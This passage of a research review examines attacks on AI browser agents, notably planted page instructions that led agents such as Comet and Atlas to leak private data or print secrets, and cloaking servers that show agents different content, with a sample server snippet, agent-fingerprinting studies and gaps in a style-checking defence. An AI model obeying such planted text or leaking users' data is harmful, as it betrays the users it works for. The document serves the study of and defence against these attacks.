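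The failure of trust persisted in mid-2026. LayerX got six AI browser tools to leak data by presenting the request as part of a game, and most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of June, according to *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026). *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) names Comet as one of the six tools.

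Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, ran a test closer to Brave's. The agent first handled private information on a page such as an email account or a pharmacy. The user then asked it to write something on an imitation Reddit page, where the researchers had planted instructions to include that information. They wrote the instructions to look like natural page content rather than relying on hiding them. Comet leaked exactly the requested data in 18 of 30 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 20 of 30 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Atlas, running GPT-5.5, also leaked it in 20 of 30.

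Two features of this test made the attack easier than Brave's. The private data was already in the agent's history, so the agent didn't have to open Gmail. The user had also asked it to post on the page, whereas a request for a summary gives an agent no reason to post anything. The results also depend on the model, and Wang and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 5, which resisted every browser attack in Anthropic's own trials. But the planted text did cause the leaks. When the researchers removed it and had the agent visit the same kinds of pages in sequence, they saw no leaks.

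## Pages that serve a different version to AI agents

Every visitor to the Reddit thread in Brave's demonstration received the comment, so any reader could have uncovered and reported it. An attacker who runs the site can avoid that risk by sending the instruction only to AI agents. Zychlinski (2025) described such an attack for JFrog, a software security company, in *A Whole New World*.

### A documentation page with a second version

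Zychlinski assumes an attacker who controls a web server and knows how the traffic of AI agents differs from that of people. The attacker may know general signs, such as the traces that common automation tools leave, or signs specific to one commercial agent. The attacker wants the agent to do something its user has not authorised, such as sending out data or installing malware, without the user or a security crawler noticing.

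The server first has to recognise the visitor. Zychlinski lists several signs it can use:

- the User-Agent header, in which software names itself
- network addresses that belong to data centres
- automation traces such as `navigator.webdriver`
- unusual screen sizes or fonts
- behaviour such as filling in a form instantly

The server can check the first two signs when a request arrives, but it needs a script in the page to check the rest. Recognizing agents this way seems feasible. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, 2026) could distinguish every tested agent from people by combining such signs.

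The server then chooses a version. It sends the harmless page to people, known crawlers and any visitor it can't identify, and the malicious page only to visitors that strongly resemble an agent. This caution makes sense for the attacker. Let *p* be the probability that a visitor is an agent, *G* the attacker's gain from reaching an agent, and *L* the loss if a person or scanner sees the malicious page. Sending that page pays only if

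*pG* > (1 − *p*)*L*, or *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

If exposure harms the attacker 99 times as much as one success benefits them, serving the malicious page is worthwhile only when the probability that the visitor is an agent exceeds 99%. A test that looks accurate can give a much lower probability. Suppose 100 of a site's 10,000 visitors are agents, and the server flags 95% of agents and 1% of people. It would then send the malicious page to 95 agents and 99 people. A User-Agent header that names ChatGPT is a much safer signal for the attacker, because ordinary browsers don't send it.

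Zychlinski tested the idea on an internal website. People who opened it saw API documentation. An agent received a page with instructions to authenticate using a secret from an environment variable, a named value that programs on the user's computer can read, and the command for printing it. The site was designed to provide the real documentation once the agent complied, so the user would get the expected answer. Zychlinski ran the test in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reports that the attack "succeeded in all cases".

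It does not report how many attempts Zychlinski made, how the server recognised Cursor, or whether Cursor asked anyone to approve the command. All three models ran in Cursor, so the result may depend as much on Cursor's permissions as on the models. A chat assistant whose fetcher can't run commands could not have read the secret.

The test also had no control condition, such as showing the authentication page to every visitor. The models would presumably have complied just as often in that case, because a model has no access to what other visitors received. The test is some evidence that agents in 2025 would give a secret to a site that made a plausible request. Serving the page only to agents does make the attack harder to discover.

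Newer models may behave differently. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) put test instructions in the headers of a server's reply and ran Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The models found the instructions but did not follow them by default. When the user had asked them to do as the site directed, they followed the instructions in seven of nine runs. A developer who tells an agent to follow a site's documentation gives the site similar authority.

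People never receive the agent's version, so its instructions can be in ordinary visible text. JFrog's *New Invisible Attack Creates Parallel Poisoned Web Only for AI Agents* contrasts this with text hidden by styling, which a scan of the user's copy can find. A filter that removes invisible elements would leave the visible instructions in place, and in Perplexity's tests, detectors were worst at recognising instructions in visible text. An agent that works only from screenshots is hard to reach with hidden text, but it would receive these instructions.

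JFrog adds that an agent can't detect it received a different version. This is true if the agent makes only one request, but a second request that looks like a person's might get the version meant for people.

### False facts about a designer and a job candidate

In October 2025, the AI security company SPLX showed that a site can mislead an agent without giving it any instructions. SPLX's *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) describes two demonstrations in which a site served different content depending on the visitor's User-Agent header. In The Hacker News, SPLX's Ivan Vlahov and Bastien Eymery describe the method as "a single conditional rule".

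The first site belonged to an invented designer, Zerphina Quortane. People saw an ordinary portfolio, while AI visitors received a profile that described her as a notorious saboteur and listed failed projects and ethical violations. SPLX reported that Atlas and other AI tools repeated the false profile, and that neither ChatGPT nor Perplexity noticed an inconsistency. Both had little to compare the profile with, because each received only one version of the page and no other sources described the invented designer.

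In the second demonstration, Atlas scored five invented job candidates from their online résumés. For one candidate, Natalie Carter, the server gave AI visitors a résumé with grander job titles and added claims of leadership. SPLX then had the same model score downloaded copies of the résumés that human visitors saw.

| Candidate | Score from the web pages | Score from the versions people saw |
|---|---|---|
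| Natalie Carter | 88 | 26 |
| Jessica Morales | 78 | 78 |
| Brian Lee | 38 | 38 |
| Marcus Nguyen | 34 | 34 |
| Danielle Price | 27 | 27 |

Carter fell from first place to last. The other four scores did not change, so the switch from web pages to files is unlikely to explain the drop. However, SPLX published only one ranking of each kind, so how much the scores vary between runs is unknown.

It is also unclear how the server recognised Atlas. SPLX lists Atlas among the visitors it identified by User-Agent, but the Columbia Journalism Review found that the agent in Atlas looks to a website like a person using Chrome. SPLX's mention of a "retrieval mode" suggests that Atlas may have obtained the pages through ChatGPT's fetcher, which identifies itself as ChatGPT-User. If so, the server's User-Agent rule might have missed Atlas when it opened the page in a browser tab.

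SPLX states that the résumé test involved no injection. Atlas did what the user asked, but with false information, so a model that refused every planted instruction would still have ranked Carter first. Checking an independent source protects better against false facts. In Zscaler's test, the real DeBank site kept every model from accepting the fake. An employer could likewise check Carter's job titles with the companies she names.

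A planted instruction can do broader damage than false information because it can make an agent use powers unrelated to its task. Comet, for example, opened Gmail when it had been asked for a summary. The two overlap when an agent acts on what it reads. If an invoice page shows agents a false account number, an agent that pays the bill will send the money to the wrong account without obeying any planted command. Zychlinski's page also combined the two, making a false statement about what the site required and asking the agent to act on it.

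### Choosing the version on the server or in the browser

The kettle shop could add another harmless marker code with a few lines on its server:

```js
app.get("/kettle", (request, response) => {
  const agent = /ChatGPT-User/.test(request.get("User-Agent"));
  response.send(agent ? "<p>Blue kettle. K11-F6TW</p>"
                      : "<p>Blue kettle.</p>");
});
```

A person who opens this page receives neither the code nor the rule for withholding it. Code 8 in the earlier example was easier to find because every visitor's browser downloaded the script containing both the text and the check for automated browsers.

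| | Server chooses | Script in the browser chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Signs it can examine | Headers and details of the connection | Browser properties, mouse movements and timing |
| Reaches a fetcher that skips scripts? | Yes | No |
| Reaches a browser agent? | If the request gives the agent away | If the script recognises the agent |
| What a person's copy contains | Neither the rule nor the agent's text | The rule, and often the agent's text |
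| Where an investigator can look | The agent's records, stored copies, the server's files | Page source, script files, the browser's network log |

A site can also combine the methods by having a script examine the browser and report to the server, which then sends the extra text only to suspected agents. The page sent to a person still contains the script but not the extra text, so an investigator who examines it would have reason to be suspicious but no proof of what agents receive.

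If the agent runs on the user's own computer, as Cursor does, that computer receives the agent's version of the page, but in reply to the agent's request and not in the tab the user later opens to check. The most useful evidence is then a record of the text the agent received, such as the one Anthropic's API returns.

Someone with access to the server may be able to find the code that decides which version to serve. Sucuri's *Google Sees Spam, You See Your Site* (2026) describes a hacked website whose code checked whether the visitor was Googlebot or another crawler and, if so, added gambling spam to the page. The site's owner saw nothing unusual when visiting. The code downloaded the spam from another domain, so searching the site's files for gambling terms could have missed it.

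An investigator without such access can try to pass for an agent by forging the User-Agent header. This is easy, and criminals already do it. PPC Land's *Scanners posing as ClaudeBot hunt credential files from 824 addresses* (2026) reports that the security firm GreyNoise found scanners using the names of 13 AI crawlers from eight companies. Anyone who sent the name ChatGPT-User to the kettle shop would receive code K11. But a more careful server could also check the network address against OpenAI's published list and send the investigator the harmless page, so receiving that page doesn't clear the site of suspicion.

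A page that recognizes AI agents by name also misses agents that don't identify themselves. When DataDome, a company that sells bot detection, asked Grok to open one page on a test site, the log showed 16 requests from 12 network addresses, and none of the requests contained the word "Grok". An attacker targeting Grok would have to recognize it by other signs, which would increase the risk of showing people the version meant for agents.

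Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues use the term "dynamic cloaking" for both methods in *AI Agent Traps*, Google DeepMind's 2026 classification of attacks. They first describe malicious text that is absent from the initial HTML and added by JavaScript or database calls while the page renders. They then describe a server that delivers the text only when it detects patterns typical of agents. The first description doesn't cover every case of the second, because a server that recognises the agent from its first request can put the instruction in the initial HTML, where even a simple fetcher will read it. A defender who looked only for text added during rendering would miss the kettle shop's new code.

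In their DeepMind paper, Franklin and colleagues write that there is evidence that malicious websites can serve agents content that people never see, citing only Zychlinski's paper. They describe the attack as a visually identical page with planted instructions. This matches Zychlinski's general description, but in the test the agent received a visibly different page. The DeepMind paper is a useful catalogue of what an attacker could do, but it contains no new experiment on cloaking and no reports of attacks on real users.

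### Markdown versions and other open differences

Sites can have honest reasons to send agents a different file. In February 2026, Cloudflare introduced a feature that converts pages to Markdown, a text format with simple marks for headings and links. The agent requests Markdown in its Accept header, which lists the kinds of file it can use. Cloudflare then gets the HTML from the site's server, converts it and sends the result. Conversion cut Cloudflare's own announcement of the feature from 16,180 tokens to 3,150. The coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode were already requesting Markdown this way, and Digiday notes that many other companies support Markdown for agents.

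Anyone can inspect the arrangement by requesting both formats. The reply also includes the header `Vary: Accept`, which indicates that the content depends on the format requested.

Converting a page to Markdown changes what the agent reads, even when no one intends to deceive it. According to Cloudflare's *Markdown for Agents* documentation, the converter removes menus, footers and scripts but copies the page's JSON-LD to the end of the file. In Chen and colleagues' tests, JSON-LD in HTML pages never reached the model, but an agent that requests Markdown may receive it. The fake documentation site that Zscaler described had placed its payment demand in JSON-LD.

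A site can also infer from a request for Markdown that its visitor is probably an agent. Search Engine Land's *Cloudflare’s Markdown for Agents AI feature has SEOs on alert* describes a demonstration of this by the search consultant David McSweeney. Cloudflare passed the agent's Accept header, which asked for Markdown, to the site's server, and the server could reply with different HTML. Cloudflare then converted that HTML to Markdown and delivered it to the agent. A server could also send agents different content without Cloudflare, but when Cloudflare does the conversion, a user might assume that the Markdown comes from the public page. Removing the header before the request reaches the site's server would prevent this trick. Franklin and colleagues see a similar danger in any rule that made agents identify themselves, since it would also show attackers which visitors to target.

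Some sites prepare a separate version for AI agents themselves. Winston Digital Marketing's *Why we serve Markdown to AI bots* explains that the company's site checks the User-Agent header for the names of AI crawlers and sends them a Markdown file. SPLX used the same kind of switch to mislead AI crawlers, but the marketing company announces what it does and invites readers to inspect the Markdown version with one command. The blog post *Giving agents a Markdown version of my blog* describes adding a hint to the HTML that a Markdown version exists. AI crawlers made hundreds of requests within an hour.

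Google's spam policy for web search defines cloaking partly by its purpose of manipulating rankings and misleading users. Outsiders can't observe that purpose, but they can compare the version served to agents with the public page. Removing menus is harmless if the facts, prices and requests still match, but inflating a job title or adding a command for the agent is not. Disclosing the agent version makes the comparison easier but doesn't show that the version is harmless, because a site could advertise its Markdown version and still plant an instruction there.

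The versions can also come to differ by accident if a site stores them separately. In Search Engine Land's article, Fabrice Canel of Microsoft says that versions no user sees are often neglected or broken, and that Microsoft's crawler would visit both to check that they are similar. A mismatch alone therefore doesn't prove deception. An old price in the agent's version may only mean that someone forgot to update it, but neglect is unlikely to explain a request to reveal a password.

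Other site owners deliberately withhold content from AI visitors or deceive them. iPullRank's *Quick Tip* suggests loading valuable passages with a script and blocking AI crawlers from the script file, so that competitors can't easily copy the text with a language model. *Scraping the Web?* describes Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth, which sends decoy pages to unwanted bots that collect training data. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* presents a tool that sets traps for AI agents trying to break into computer systems. The tool protected all 11 practice machines in the paper's tests.

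Using these measures against scrapers is defensible, but their effects depend on the site identifying scrapers correctly. If a site mistook a shopper's agent for a scraper and sent it decoys, the shopper could get a false answer even though the site meant its customers no harm.

### No confirmed attack by late 2026

As of late 2026, no malicious site has been publicly confirmed to serve planted instructions only to AI agents. Zychlinski and SPLX built their own test sites. Later accounts sometimes present such tests as real attacks. For example, Aviatrix, a network security company, wrongly attributes SPLX's October 2025 cloaking demonstrations to "threat actors".

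The known attacks on agents used other methods. The two campaigns that Zscaler found used CSS and JSON-LD to hide text, and the scam advertisement that Unit 42 reported used styling and scripts. TechRadar's *Criminals and scammers are using hacked websites and expired domain names* describes casino spam that influenced ChatGPT's recommendations. Spammers can get this result by taking over a site that ChatGPT already relies on, without serving ChatGPT a different page.

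Sucuri's case is the closest, because a real attacker used a server to show crawlers text that people did not receive. The text was spam aimed at search rankings, not instructions for an agent. Such spam might still reach an AI assistant indirectly, since Gemini can answer from text that Googlebot has already collected.

Andrews also searched the HTTP headers of 217 million responses in Common Crawl's September 2026 archive. On 139 sites, a header recorded whether the server had classified the visitor as an AI bot, and 136 of them had classified the archive's crawler as one. Another 30 sites sent injection attempts in their headers, of which 22 were pranks. Andrews had only the crawler's copy of each response, so she could not tell whether any of these sites would have sent a person something different.

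The lack of confirmed cases may be partly because attackers don't need this method. Simpler ones still work on some models, as Zscaler's payment test showed. Technical difficulty is a less convincing explanation, because the attacker Sucuri described already served search engines a different page from the one other visitors saw. Such attacks may also exist undetected, because a malicious server can send Common Crawl's crawler the harmless page, so finding none in the archive doesn't set an upper limit on how common they are.

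To confirm a case, an investigator would need to capture the versions of a page served to an agent and to a person at nearly the same time, and find an instruction only in the agent's version. The investigator would then have to repeat both visits and see the same difference each time, because a single difference could come from a rotating advertisement or an edit by the page's owner.

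## Two test websites that recorded how agents behave

An attacker who wants only AI agents to see an instruction has to distinguish them from people with very few mistakes. Zychlinski argued that agents are easy to detect because their fingerprints are much more uniform than those of human visitors. In 2026, two university groups tested how well agents can be detected, using websites that recorded each visitor's requests, clicks, keystrokes and pointer movements. One group also built pages where something appears only after a hover, a click or a delay, which gives some evidence on whether agents find such content.

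### Seven agents and 56 students

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) studied seven browser agents: OpenAI's Atlas and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and the open-source Browser Use and Skyvern. ChatGPT Agent and Manus run on their companies' servers, and the other five run on the user's computer. Each agent made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, putting keyboards in a shopping cart and posting a summary of a forum thread. For comparison, 56 students did the same tasks in 546 sessions on their own computers. Each visitor got a private copy of the site at a random address, so the researchers knew who had produced each recording.

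A script in the pages collected 418 browser features, such as screen size, fonts and the number of processor cores, and 50 features of typing, scrolling and pointer movement. Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions to identify whether each came from a person or from one of seven agents, then tested it on the rest.

They scored the classifier with F1, which combines two measures. Precision, *P*, is the share of the sessions given a label that really belong to it. Recall, *R*, is the share of the sessions belonging to a label that the classifier finds. Then

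*F1* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a classifier labels 100 sessions as Comet, is right about 80 of them and misses another 80 Comet sessions. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62. A perfect classifier scores 1 on all three measures.

With browser features alone, the classifier had an F1 of 0.82. With behavioural features it reached 0.999, and with both it made no mistakes.

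The classifier mostly confused Atlas, Claude and Browser Use with one another, so its score of 0.82 understates its usefulness to an attacker who has one instruction for all agents. No student's browser had the same fingerprint as an agent's, but the five local agents ran on three computers, none of which belonged to a student, so a match was unlikely. Wang and colleagues warn against concluding that agents and people never share a fingerprint.

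### An agent in its user's own browser

Atlas, Claude and Browser Use were hard to tell apart because all three use Chromium-based browsers and report the computer's real characteristics. On the researchers' Mac, they produced identical fingerprints.

An agent and its own user can also look the same to a website. Claude for Chrome, for example, is an extension that runs in the user's existing browser. If the user later opens the same page by hand, the site detects the same fonts, screen and processor, and probably the same home network address. To hide an instruction from the user, who is the person most likely to check the page, the site would have to tell the two apart, and it can't do that from browser features.

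Agents that run on company servers stand out more. Manus had no installed fonts and nearly always reported a Linux computer with 4 GB of memory. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and a single font, Calibri, even when it claimed to be running on a Mac. Skyvern runs locally but replaces some of the computer's details, so it reported New York time on a machine where the other agents reported Los Angeles time.

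### How agents type, scroll and point

Typing separated agents from people most clearly. The table gives the average times that Wang and colleagues measured, in thousandths of a second.

| Visitor | How it enters text | Gap between keys | Time each key is held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Keystrokes | 120 | 97 |
| Skyvern | Keystrokes for the last 20 characters, the rest inserted at once | 9.5 | 11.3 |
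| Browser Use | Keystrokes | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude | Fills the field directly, but types if told to | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Atlas, Comet, ChatGPT Agent | Paste | – | – |

Students' typing also varied far more from one keystroke to the next, and they often pressed a key before releasing the last one. ChatGPT Agent was also recognizable because it pasted with Ctrl+V even when its browser reported running on a Mac, where the shortcut is Cmd+V.

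People usually scroll smoothly, but the agents scrolled in jumps. Skyvern and Manus often jumped straight to an element, which suggests that they got its position from the DOM. Others, such as Claude and Comet, scrolled in several short bursts, perhaps because they looked at each new screenful before continuing.

The students' pointers moved in continuous curves. An agent's pointer appeared where the agent was about to click, and the page recorded one movement followed immediately by the click.

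A shopper moving the mouse to the reviews button can trigger the kettle page's tooltip (code 7) by accident, but an agent whose pointer jumps straight to the button will not. Text that a script creates on hover is therefore more likely to reach a person than an agent, which is the opposite of what the attacker wants.

The jumping pointer seems to come from the software that operates the browser, not from the model. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright. They traced the difference between these sessions and human ones to Playwright, which does not produce the stream of small pointer and wheel signals that a physical mouse does. Many agents use Playwright or similar tools, so one detector might recognise several of them, but a change to a tool could remove the sign from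 every agent that uses it.

Choudhary and colleagues also found that conventional bot detection can fail on agents. They trained four kinds of classifier to label visitors as either humans or bots. Three labelled between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions as human, while the fourth detected every agent. The classifiers they retrained with a separate label for agents also detected every agent. However, the human recordings came from people solving CAPTCHA puzzles, while Claude filled in forms and read articles, so some of the difference between humans and agents may reflect the task.

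### Six agents and the headers they send

*Whose Agent Are You?* tested AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, all running GPT-5.4 mini, along with agents based on computer-use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each agent visited seven short pages 30 times. The pages covered five scenarios, one of them in three versions. The researchers told the agents to perform one natural interaction on each page and then move on, without trying to solve it completely. Thirty people received similar instructions.

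The server recorded the headers of every request. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents always sent the name HeadlessChrome, which identifies a headless browser, in `Sec-CH-UA`, the header that lists the browser's brand and version. AutoGen did so in 93% of requests, although its User-Agent header usually identified the browser as Microsoft Edge. These four agents also nearly always left out `Accept-Language`, a header that states the visitor's preferred languages and that ordinary browsers normally send.

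Browser Use included the language header. Its `Sec-CH-UA` header did not name a headless browser, but its User-Agent header usually did. 89% of its requests contained combinations of headers that the researchers consider impossible in a real browser, such as an image request marked as coming from outside any page, although a browser loads an embedded image because a page contains it. Skyvern's headers were the closest to a person's.

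A site can learn a lot from headers like these before it sends anything, but they partly reflect how the researchers started the browsers. According to Google's documentation for its computer-use tool, the model receives screenshots and suggests actions, while the developer supplies the browser and the software that carries out those actions. Google's sample code opens a browser with a visible window, so that browser would probably not send the name HeadlessChrome. AutoGen's browser runs headless by default, as Microsoft's *autogen_ext.agents.web_surfer* shows.

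The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents sent almost identical headers, perhaps because the researchers ran all three models in the same kind of browser. This explanation is simpler than the suggestion in *Whose Agent Are You?* that the three may share infrastructure. The two studies also tested different Claude products. *FP-Agent* tested an extension in an ordinary browser and *Whose Agent Are You?* tested a model operating a headless one, so a site that recognised the second could easily miss the first.

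As in *FP-Agent*, the classifier did best with behaviour, labelling every session correctly. With headers alone, its accuracy was 82%, and it mainly confused the three similar agents. Its F1 for people was 0.95, but this may overstate how well an attacker could recognise people. All 30 people used the researchers' own laptop, to protect their privacy, and the classifier may have learned to recognise that laptop. The F1 for people fell only to 0.94 when the researchers removed features that could identify a particular computer or browser, but 30 sessions on one laptop still can't represent the variety of people's browsers.

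### A button that appears on hover

The second scenario involved a click. The third was a panel with a button that appears only while the pointer is over the panel. The fifth involved a delay. The table gives results by agent for only the hover and delay pages because the paper doesn't include them for the click page.

| Agent | What it mainly reads | Clicked the hover-only button? | Skipped the delay scenario in all 30 runs? |
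|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Accessibility tree and marked screenshots | Yes | No |
| Browser Use | DOM | Yes | No |
| Skyvern | Screenshots and a list of page elements | No | Yes |
| Claude | Screenshots | No | Yes |
| Gemini | Screenshots | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT | Screenshots | No | Yes |

*Whose Agent Are You?* does not report in how many runs AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the hover-only button, or how they found it. They may have moved the pointer over the panel and seen the button appear, or found it in the page's structure without hovering. The researchers designed the page to distinguish these possibilities, but the published results don't show which occurred.

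The second explanation fits Browser Use, which could have found the button in the DOM if styling merely hid it. An agent that reads the DOM might also receive an instruction that styling hides until someone hovers, but not one that a script creates on hover, as on the kettle page.

The agents that rely on screenshots could have hovered. Google's tool includes an action that moves the pointer without clicking, and Google's earlier Gemini 2.5 model had one called `hover_at`. But the agents had little reason to hover, since nothing on the screen showed that a button was there and the instructions encouraged them to keep going.

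Agents do much better when a task requires such an action. *ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 2,910 short tasks involving 97 kinds of page element. On average, six models completed 89.2% of the tasks in the family that includes tooltips, hover cards and pop-up windows. Agents that worked only from screenshots completed 80.7%, and agents using the Browser Use software completed 96.4%. These results show that agents can open such elements when they have a reason to, but do not measure how often they do so unprompted.

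How a developer builds an element also affects whether agents can use it. *Affora* (Gao, 2026) compared plain HTML with eight popular libraries of ready-made page elements and found that failures clustered where choices appear only after an interaction. Agents completed the tooltip task in all three attempts with plain HTML, but in only 13 of 27 attempts across all nine versions, including plain HTML. With three attempts per version, the differences between individual libraries may be due to chance. Even so, many agents would probably never receive an instruction that an attacker put in a tooltip.

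### Text revealed by a click

In the second scenario, the page showed an argument in a scrolling panel, and clicking a button at the bottom revealed a passage with the opposing argument. This resembles the reviews on the kettle page, code 6. The paper does not state which agents opened the passage. AutoGen, which hardly moved the pointer on most pages, moved it more on this one, but that doesn't show that it clicked the button or read the passage.

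The flight-booking task in *FP-Agent* is better evidence. It required every agent to open a date picker and several drop-down menus, and all seven completed it. The prompt told them they would need to click these elements, so the task again measured ability.

In ComponentBench, the average for elements that reveal content gradually was lower, at 72.1%. Two of the five kinds lowered it: draggable dividers for resizing a window (38.3%) and feeds that load more items as the user scrolls (53.3%). Every kind had the same number of tasks, so the other three, which include collapsible panels, must have averaged about 90%. An agent trying to read collapsed text can therefore usually reach it, but has more trouble reaching text far down an endless feed.

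The main problem for an attacker who hides an instruction behind a click is that the agent needs a reason to click. An agent asked about a kettle's reviews will probably press "Show reviews", but an agent checking the price can finish without pressing it and never receive code 6. The attacker therefore has to put the instruction behind something the agent's task is likely to need, which a person doing the same task would probably open too.

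### A popup that arrives late

In the fifth scenario, a confirmation popup appeared 1.5 to 3 seconds after a click. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped it in all 30 runs.

This result isn't enough to conclude that agents don't wait for late text, because the scenario was always last. The researchers think the four agents dropped it because they plan their list of pages in advance and tend to lose the final item. AutoGen and Browser Use, which decide one step at a time, were less prone to this. Changing the order of the pages would have helped separate the effect of the delay from the effect of coming last.

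The study's header data complicates this explanation. It appears to include 210 page loads for each of the four agents, or exactly seven per run. If so, the agents did open the last page but left without doing what the scenario called for.

Even an agent that clicked might have missed the popup, which takes at least 1.5 seconds to appear. Google's sample code waits one second after each action before taking the next screenshot, so the agent would see the popup only if it took another step on the page or chose to wait, which Google's tool allows. Microsoft says AutoGen can also wait for slow pages.

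Gao's tests also included "toasts", small messages that appear after an action and soon vanish. Agents completed 10 of 27 toast tasks. A toast can disappear between two looks at the page, and the popup in the fifth scenario could appear after the agent's last look. Both results suggest that text tied to a particular moment is an unreliable way to reach an agent.

### What the site knows when it has to choose

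The most accurate signs of whether a visitor is an agent, such as pointer movements, are available only after the page loads. The server receives the request headers earlier, before it sends the page.

| Signs | When the site has them | What it can still change | Visitors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and network address | With the first request | The first page | Agents in the user's own browser |
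| Browser features | After a script has run | The open page, or a later one | Fetchers, and agents in the user's own browser |
| Behaviour | After the visitor has acted | The open page, or a later one | Fetchers, and agents that read without acting |

To identify visitors by their behaviour, a site needs a script that watches them and then either adds text to the open page or reports to the server before the next request. *Whose Agent Are You?* proposes the second method for protecting content, where the site identifies the visitor on a harmless first page before serving the real content. An attacker could do the same, but everyone who opened the first page would receive the script.

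Identification also takes time. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, the classifier's F1 score passed 0.6 after three requests when it used all the signs together. It depended mainly on headers and connection details at first, and behaviour contributed more as the visit went on. In *FP-Agent*, the classifier that combined browser features and behaviour reached its best performance after about a minute, while the one that used behaviour alone needed about three minutes. Most agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so an agent could leave before a site had collected the best evidence.

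Some agents produce no behaviour for a website to measure. Comet could read the Reddit thread it summarised without clicking, so the site would have recorded a real person's pointer movements and scrolling. Neither study included sessions in which a user and an agent shared a tab.

Existing commercial tools may not solve the problem for a site. Wang and colleagues turned on Cloudflare's free AI bot controls and had their seven agents repeat the three tasks. The controls stopped only Manus, probably because it identifies itself. They also blocked some requests from Anthropic's and Perplexity's servers, but Claude and Comet, which were running on the researchers' computers, kept working.

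### How far the results apply

The near-perfect scores come from small tests with known agents on pages the researchers built. An attacker with a public site would need much stronger evidence. In the earlier example of a site with 100 agents among 10,000 visitors, a detector that found 95 of the agents could not wrongly flag even one of the 9,900 people if the attacker had to be more than 99% sure that a flagged visitor was an agent.

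Neither study can show that a detector is this accurate. *FP-Agent* tested its classifier on about 109 student sessions. Even with no mistakes in 109 sessions, the error rate could be as high as 2.7%, by the 3/*n* rule used earlier for web searches. At that rate, the site would show the malicious page to about 270 people. *Whose Agent Are You?* had 30 human sessions, so the error rate there could be as high as about 10%. The true rates may be far lower, but sessions from the same student are not independent, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent sessions would. An attacker could reduce the risk by acting only on the most unusual visitors, such as a Linux computer with no fonts, but would then miss most agents in ordinary browsers.

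F1 also treats missed agents and wrongly flagged people alike, although the second mistake costs the attacker far more.

Results from one site may not apply to another. When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 for behaviour fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, because people and agents act differently on a booking form than in a forum. Adding browser features raised it to at least 0.93, but those features came from the same computers as in training. The students are also a narrow sample. Someone who uses a screen reader, pastes from a password manager or navigates by keyboard would show some of the same signs as an agent.

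The classifiers can also choose only among the types of visitor they were trained on, so a new agent would get the label of whichever known agent or person it most resembled. Known agents can change too. ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint varied during the *FP-Agent* study, probably because OpenAI updated it, and *Whose Agent Are You?* did not test its classifier on later versions of the same agents. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, November 2026) reported that an agent designed to avoid detection could pass many existing checks. A site that hides instructions from people would send such an agent the harmless page that people see.

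## Defences that compare what a page shows with what an agent reads

A defender can look for hidden instructions by checking which words the browser displays in one copy of the page, or by comparing the copies that different visitors receive. A check that covers only one of the four conditions (scripts, clicks, the visitor's identity and time) can miss instructions that depend on the others. Other defences limit what an agent can do after reading hidden text, without trying to detect the text.

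### Checking the style of each piece of text

Lan and Kaul (2026), in *The Cognitive Firewall*, describe a prototype from eBay that checks pages in three stages:

1. The Sentinel, a browser extension, goes through the text in the DOM and asks the browser for the computed style around each piece, which is the style that results from all the page's CSS rules. If the opacity is below 0.1 or the font size is close to zero, it blocks the page. Otherwise it asks Gemini Nano, a small model built into Chrome, whether the text is malicious.
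2. The Planner, a larger model on a server, looks for manipulation in the remaining text and writes a plan for the task.
3. The Guard checks each planned request against a list of permitted domains. It also blocks requests that would change data if the user only asked for information.

Lan and Kaul generated 1,000 samples, of which 322 were harmless tasks and 678 were attacks. About 240 attacks hid text with CSS, 250 used phrases meant to override the model's instructions, and 188 requested a harmful action such as a deletion.

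| Stage | Attacks stopped | Share of all attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 89 | 13.1% |
| Planner | 323 | 47.6% |
| Guard | 259 | 38.2% |
| None | 6 | 0.88% |

Even if all 89 attacks that the Sentinel stopped were hidden-text attacks, it caught only 37% of that group. The published procedure suggests why. It tests opacity and font size, but some of the attacks used `z-index: -1`, which can put text behind another element. It also examines only the element directly around the text, and CSS opacity is not inherited. In this harmless example, the browser draws nothing but reports the paragraph's own opacity as 1:

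```html
<div style="opacity:0"><p>K12-Y3GD</p></div>
```

A better check would multiply the opacities of all the enclosing elements.

The low overall failure rate also needs some caution, because Lan and Kaul put the attack success rate without any defence at 100%, apparently by counting every unblocked attack as a success. Real models ignore many planted instructions, so the test measures how well the filters block attacks, not how often an agent would obey the instructions. In a further 300 attacks designed to get around the defence, the Sentinel stopped none and the other two stages stopped all but two.

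A style check can find text that a script has added if the check runs after the script. It can't detect cloaking, because the page served to the agent can display the instruction openly. Text that appears after a click is usually visible by the time a second check runs, so the check misses it too.

### Useful text that browsers don't display

A stricter filter could remove all text that the page doesn't display. On the kettle page, it would remove the invisible paragraph (code 4) but also the delivery details in the collapsed panel (code 5). It would keep the paragraph that appears only in automated browsers (code 8).

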